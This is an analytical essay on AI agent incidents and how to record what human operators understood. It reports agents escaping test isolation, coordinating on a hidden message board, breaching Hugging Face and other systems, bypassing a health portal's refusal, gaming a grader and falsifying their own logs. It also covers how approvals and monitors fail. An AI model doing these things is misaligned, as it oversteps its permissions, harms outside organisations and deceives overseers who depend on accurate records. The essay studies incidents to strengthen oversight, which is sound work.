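| | When the agents acted | When the company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke into its servers on 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Medicare portal | June | August | One to three months |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | At most four months for the earliest breach |

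### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They also used this service as a message board.

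| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posts the first request for help on the service | |
| About 26 May | They reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | They gain administrator access to the service | After an alert, responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
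| 4–7 July | Their heavy use makes the service crash | Responders find the administrator-level breach and rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | They reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face's servers | |
| 19 July | They break into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert arrives at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
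| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

By 27 June, responders had correctly identified the message board and the test behind it. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought the agents could do no harm outside the test environment, or that probing a network was normal in a hacking test. They may also have been reluctant to interrupt an important experiment.

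A week later, the message board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to the report. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew something important that the people handling the next incident did not. Similarly, the captain of Lion Air 043 didn't tell the engineer about the cutout switches.

Whoever approved the restart on 7 July probably believed the rebuild had solved the problem. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed, which was some evidence that it had. About 35 hours after those attempts, agents got out through a different flaw. Air France made a similar judgement in 2008, when it decided that its airspeed failures posed no immediate danger.

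Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, although the signs are clearer in hindsight than they were to the responders, who didn't know which of their alerts would matter.

The alert that led to the discovery was about a break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

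On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, and the two companies identified the attacker by comparing their evidence.

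### Delays of months

The Medicare incident happened in June, while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When a statistics portal rejected the agent's request for information, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

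OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by writing to a general email inbox. The agent had acted in June, between 72 and 101 days earlier depending on the day. OpenAI said an internal review had found the activity. OpenAI was then searching records of past training for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack. That search may have found the Medicare access, but this is only an inference from the timing.

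The government's own systems had not detected the access either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's investigation will examine why. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The refusal and the workaround fit that description, but they don't show whether the agent recognized the refusal as a prohibition or treated it as a technical fault. The agent's transcript might help settle this, if OpenAI kept it.

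Less is known about the Anthropic incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they involved three models in misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. Anthropic could count those systems, so some record of the package's activity must have survived.

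The word "misconfigured" suggests that staff believed the models could reach only practice targets. If so, their mistake resembles that of the crew in the Strasbourg crash, who probably set something other than what they intended. The dates don't show whether Anthropic noticed each breach at the time or found all three in a later search, so four months is only an upper limit on the delay.

### Seventy thousand messages

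The investigators at OpenAI had more text than they could read, whereas air accident investigators often have too little recorded speech. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

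They spent six days at OpenAI. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. A token, the unit of text that language models process, is about three-quarters of an English word, so a transcript of one million tokens would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

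The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't catch any of the agents lying, but could not rule it out.

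The records also had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. The investigators had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and they don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Flight data usually shows what the automation did, but these records left part of that unknown.

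In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the log so that it showed one command when a different one had run. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But OpenAI supplied the altered transcripts, so its statement is hard to reconcile with them unless the graders and monitors use different copies. Crash investigators sometimes work with damaged tapes, but they don't normally have to check whether the autopilot altered the flight data.

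The message board would also have been too busy for anyone to follow live. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about one every nine seconds. Most were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding context.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' written reasoning is in some ways better evidence than a cockpit voice recording, because it covers nearly every step, not just what someone chose to say aloud. It has already corrected one early account. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers and may not have considered this cheating. But one agent wrote "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often described what they were doing as unintended. One agent refused to take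 part because it judged the activity malicious.

The two main reports still give different purposes for the attack. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. Agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows they assumed the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Without the written reasoning, it would have been very hard to explain why agents that had the answers kept attacking.

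To compare the motives, the investigators had an AI agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Most of these agents apparently had both motives, so the two reports disagree less than they seem to.

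Other evidence doesn't depend on the agents' own words. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they could not complete a task properly, but it fits both accounts of what they wanted from Hugging Face.

One of the investigators also discussed the attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the repost on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That explains much of what they did, but it explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. However, some of these agents had written that they expected to be disqualified anyway and so had little to lose.

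Written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason for an action that did not cause it. One way to test a reason is to change the circumstances and see whether the model acts differently, but the investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. Outside readers have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 excerpts word for word, so they paraphrased others.

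### Misreading and not looking

In the air accidents, the pilots had the displays in front of them. Even at San Francisco, the NTSB estimated that the instructor missed the low speed for only about 17 seconds. A machine log can look the same whether someone saw evidence of what the system was doing and drew the wrong conclusion, or wasn't looking. Someone who wasn't looking may have had no belief about what the system was doing at that moment, only a general expectation that nothing was wrong.

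In the Hugging Face incident, people at OpenAI examined the agents' activity on 27 June and again in early July, but underestimated it. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert about the agents and no action to stop them between the restart on 7 July and the alert on 19 July, so probably nobody was looking during that period. Present evidence suggests that nobody was looking at the Medicare access either, at OpenAI until August or at the Australian agency until the notice arrived. The Anthropic breaches seem to have begun with a false belief about the test settings. It is unclear whether anyone was watching the tests as they ran.

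The difference affects how much an alarm would help. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its detection of this behaviour after the attack, so it makes this claim with hindsight. An alert could have helped on 9 July, when apparently nobody was looking. But on 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

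The published reports contain far more about the agents' reasoning than about the staff's. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and the test. None was about what staff had believed, and OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but those conversations were about the agents and the data. One reader of the report's LessWrong version called for "NTSB-level access" in future cases.

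Most of what is known about the staff's beliefs therefore comes from OpenAI, which worked with outside lawyers on its response and had its reputation to protect. Its account needs the same caution as Boeing's explanation of its assumptions about pilots. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Messages written at the time are better evidence of what people thought than later statements, but these messages concern the Australian government's handling of the breach, not the people training the agent.

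The on-call staff could still be asked why they advised on 27 June that the test could continue, but like the Asiana pilots, they would answer knowing how it ended.

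## Ways to record what operators of AI systems understand

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have written down why they thought the ExploitGym test could continue and what they expected the agents to do next. Investigators could then have compared those expectations with what happened, without relying on anyone's memory. Asking operators for this is much easier in an office than in a cockpit, because an agent waiting for approval has already stopped. But their answers would be useful only if they were honest and investigators had some way to judge whether they were right.

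### From the ethical black box to agent incident reports

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would store a robot's data, including the internal states of the component that governs its ethical decisions. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for recording the robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. Investigators still had to ask people what they had believed. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident in which volunteer investigators interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then compared their accounts with the recorded data.

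Proposals for AI agents call for more detailed records of the machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs of an agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation. Its framework, which draws on the study of human error, sorts the agent's mistakes into failures to observe, understand, decide and act. It has no separate category for an operator who misunderstood the agent.

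*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent security incident should contain. The list includes the agent's messages with its user, its reasoning, the tools it used and how much autonomy it had in practice. It has no entry for what the user believed, although the paper acknowledges that such an incident may have no single truth, only different "realities".

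Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest leaving narrative text out of standard reports to protect privacy. That would exclude operators' explanations in their own words, which are some of the best evidence of what they thought. A company could keep these explanations in its own files and report only a category, such as "operator expected a different action".

### Five kinds of evidence

The simplest addition to a machine log is a copy of the operator's screen at the moment of approval. The BEA could only partly reconstruct what the right-hand display showed on Air France 447, but a company can save the contents of a web page at almost no cost.

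The display can greatly affect what operators approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. Participants who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the user's restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. If a log contains only the word "approved", an investigator can't tell what information the operator had. A saved copy of the screen would show that, but not whether the operator read it.

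An operator could also predict what the agent will do before approving its action. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a method that companies could adapt. Participants saw a yes/no question and a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason. They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong. Operators would need the same instruction, because they might otherwise predict what the agent should do instead of what it will do.

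The operator makes the prediction before the outcome, so hindsight can't influence it, which makes it the most direct evidence of belief among the five. The company should store it where the agent can't read or change it, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own logs.

Asking operators for a short reason when they override an agent would show why they thought they were stopping it. But a form that appeared only at an override would have recorded nothing at OpenAI on 27 June, so companies should also ask for a reason when someone examines an alert and lets the agent continue.

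A company could find out what operators know, even when they have no decision to make, by pausing the work and asking them. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness* dates to 1988, does this in simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks what the person has noticed, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulation's actual state. A company might ask an AI agent's operator which folder the agent is working in, whether it can reach the internet and what it will do next. Wrong answers would show that the operator had stopped following the agent, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

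Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025) that the need to freeze a simulation limits SAGAT's use in real work. This limit matters less for an AI agent that a company can pause safely, though pausing one halfway through a payment could cause problems.

*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freezing a task to question the operator, and examines eye movements as an alternative. That alternative looks poor for people overseeing AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and heart activity of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Neither measure reliably distinguished tasks in which participants fixed the agent's hidden mistakes from tasks in which they missed them.

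The last option is to replay a case to other operators without telling them how it ended. Like simulator experiments with pilots, this would show whether others make the same mistake. The results would be evidence about the display and training more than about the first operator. A replay would be much cheaper than re-enacting a flight, because a saved screen can reproduce most of what the first operator saw. The company would have to mix in harmless cases, or participants would guess that something was wrong.

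### One approval, recorded two ways

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its file storage, and an operator approves each deletion. The agent requests approval to delete everything older than 90 days in a folder called "exports". The operator approves, and the company loses 372 customer reports.

| | Machine-only entry | Entry with the operator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Delete files older than 90 days in "exports" | The same |
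| Screen | Not stored | The request and the folder name, without a list of files |
| Prediction | None | "It will remove about 40 old test files." Confidence 4 out of 5 |
| Decision | Approved after 25 seconds | The same |
| Result | 412 files deleted, 372 of them customer reports | The same |

The machine-only entry fits three explanations. The operator may have known about the reports and thought nobody needed them, expected to lose only test files, or approved the request without thinking about it. His prediction makes the second explanation by far the most likely. It also suggests adding a list of files to the screen, which had none. It doesn't show why he expected test files, but perhaps the agent had deleted some from the same folder the week before.

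One prediction says little about how well he understands the agent in general. Suppose the company asks him for a prediction at 20 randomly chosen approvals, and 14 turn out to be correct. His score is 14/20, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.7, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. The company therefore can't tell whether he predicts the agent correctly about half the time or more than four times in five. With 140 correct predictions out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

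Even a precise score could mislead. If the agent did something routine in 14 of the 20 cases, an operator who wrote "the usual" every time would also score 70%. The company should compare the real operator's score with that baseline and look separately at the cases when the agent did something unusual. It also needs to decide in advance what counts as correct. In this example, it might check which files the operator expected to lose and how many.

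### How well people check agents

Recent studies suggest that operators would often predict wrongly, because they often miss what an agent is about to do. The largest study comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

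Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the answer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But other studies found the same weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of the 238 that went too far (40.3%).

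The rates differ partly because the tests were different. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were forbidden, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Dangerous requests are rare at work, so the Anthropic test was more realistic in that respect.

People are also poor judges of whether they have checked well enough. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants code that passed the visible tests but had hidden defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A log of only operators' confidence ratings would therefore have shown high confidence in most of the failures. Asking operators for a specific prediction would be more useful, because someone can check it.

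The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

Participants' alertness may also have faded quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks, but when a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, sampled questions might briefly make operators more careful, as they can with pilots.

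### When there is no manual

Investigators of the Asiana 214 crash could tell that the trainee's belief about the autothrottle was false, because Boeing had documented what the autothrottle did in HOLD mode. The developer of a learned system often can't predict what it will do in a given situation, so there may be no document to check an operator's belief against.

A model's explanations of its own behaviour are a poor substitute for a manual. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations helped participants predict a model's answers, but the questions were simple yes/no ones and the explanations all came from GPT-4, an old model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, which are closer to what an accident investigator would need to understand. Other AI models tried to predict how two models would respond when the researchers changed the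 input, and the two models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions.

The operator's goal may change too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average price or the highest. Others changed their goals after seeing the agent's findings. An investigator who judged an operator by his original instructions could mistake a change of mind for a misunderstanding.

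Investigators can run the agent again to get part of the missing standard for judging an operator's understanding. Suppose they restart the file-storage agent 100 times from the same saved state, and it deletes customer reports in 10 of the runs. An operator who had put the risk at 10% understood the agent well, and one who had said it could never happen was wrong, whether or not the agent deleted reports on their shift.

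Scoring each forecast against a single outcome is a much weaker test. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true risk is 10%, the first operator would average 0.09 over many cases and the second 0.10, so telling them apart would take a great many approvals.

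Investigators can rerun an agent only if the developer has kept it. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and settings, including the random seeds that help reproduce a run. Websites and files that the agent used may have changed since the original run. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators couldn't rerun the main model.

Engineers can test whether some beliefs are true. For example, they can test whether an agent can reach the internet, which depends on the network and the agent's permissions. The most important belief at OpenAI was probably of this kind, since the company relied on isolation to contain the agents. The lack of a manual matters more for beliefs about what an agent will choose to do than for beliefs about what it can reach.

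### Workload, box-ticking and invented reasons

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an operator must already pursue his own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing harm. If he handled 200 approvals a day and spent 20 seconds on a prediction for each, that would add 67 minutes of work. Asking for a prediction at only one approval in 20 would cut that to a little over three minutes, but the company would then probably have no prediction for the one approval that caused an accident.

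Careless answers are harder to prevent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off, either entirely or for shell commands. People who avoid a one-click question will not write a careful sentence each time. They may also copy the agent's description of its action. Copying would be harder if the question were about something the screen doesn't show, such as how many files the action will delete.

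The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or plans may need changing more often. Either way, it is better to ask for a prediction on a plan than on a single command, because there are fewer plans and each covers more of the work.

Operators might also invent reasons, sometimes without knowing it. Someone who stopped an agent on a vague suspicion may write down a tidy explanation because the form requires one. Investigators should compare a stated reason with the person's actions, as they did with the Asiana pilots' statements. Even a poor reason can be informative. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable". That was a poor reason to accept an answer, but the designers learned from it what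 had misled people.

Researchers have already collected such statements in detail. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) is a dataset that pairs people's actions in joint tasks with their beliefs about the team's goal and their partner's intention. However, these people were study participants and had less reason to protect themselves than employees would.

### Who may read the answers

A manager could use a file of wrong predictions to rank operators or dismiss them, and operators who feared this would write predictions too vague to be wrong. One reason to forbid such use is that 20 answers are too few to separate a good operator from a poor one fairly, as the 48% to 85% interval shows. A company also has little justification for recording operators' eyes or heart rates, because those signals revealed little about their checking.

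The answers could also be used against the company in court. If the operator in the example had written that he expected to lose only test files, a customer's lawyer could argue that the company let him approve deletions he didn't understand. Company lawyers may therefore advise against asking the question. Not asking would put the next customer at risk, and the company might still look negligent, as an airline might if it stopped collecting incident reports.

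Aviation dealt with a similar conflict by legally limiting the use of recordings. Its rules on incident reports, in Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which employers do not punish staff for honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the serious incidents that the AI Act requires providers to report.

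Those rules would need adapting because an independent agency usually investigates an air accident, whereas an AI company may be the operator's employer, the first investigator and a possible defendant. If the rules kept the operator's answers from courts but let managers read them freely, they would benefit the company more than the operator. An independent body, or at least a separate team like the gatekeepers in flight data monitoring, should hold the answers.

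The protection should cover only what operators volunteer, such as predictions, reasons and answers to sampled questions. The machine log, the saved screen and the decision should stay available to people who have been harmed. A rejected job applicant could still show that a recruiter had approved 60 rejections in five minutes.

### Simpler systems and better displays

Even so, a critic could say that the money would be better spent on preventing misunderstandings, as the new display after Strasbourg was meant to do. Hossain and colleagues offer some evidence that better displays help with agents too. When they rearranged the facts in the full log around the consequence of the action, approvals of forbidden requests fell from 32.5% to 24.2%. After adjustment, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase), so the new layout may have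 made no difference. Adding the missing information had a larger effect than rearranging the full log.

A clearer display can also give false reassurance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The test was small, but it shows why designers should measure what people understand as well as how quickly they work.

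The evidence is stronger for limiting what the agent can do. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that traced where the agent's files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction. For one agent, the monitor reduced the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0% and interfered little with legitimate work. Fixed limits like these also provide part of the manual that the agent lacks, because an operator's belief about them is either right or wrong.

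For single commands, people may add very little to an automated check. Anthropic reports that its check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and that the human testers had caught only six of the 116 it allowed. If independent tests confirm this, companies would do better to automate most of these approvals than to study why people get them wrong.

But people would still decide what the automated check allows and what to do when it raises an alarm. A clearer display of individual commands would not have helped OpenAI's staff decide whether to continue or restart their test. Such decisions are also rare, and writing down a prediction and a reason for each would take only a few minutes, so a company that can add only one new kind of record should start with this one.
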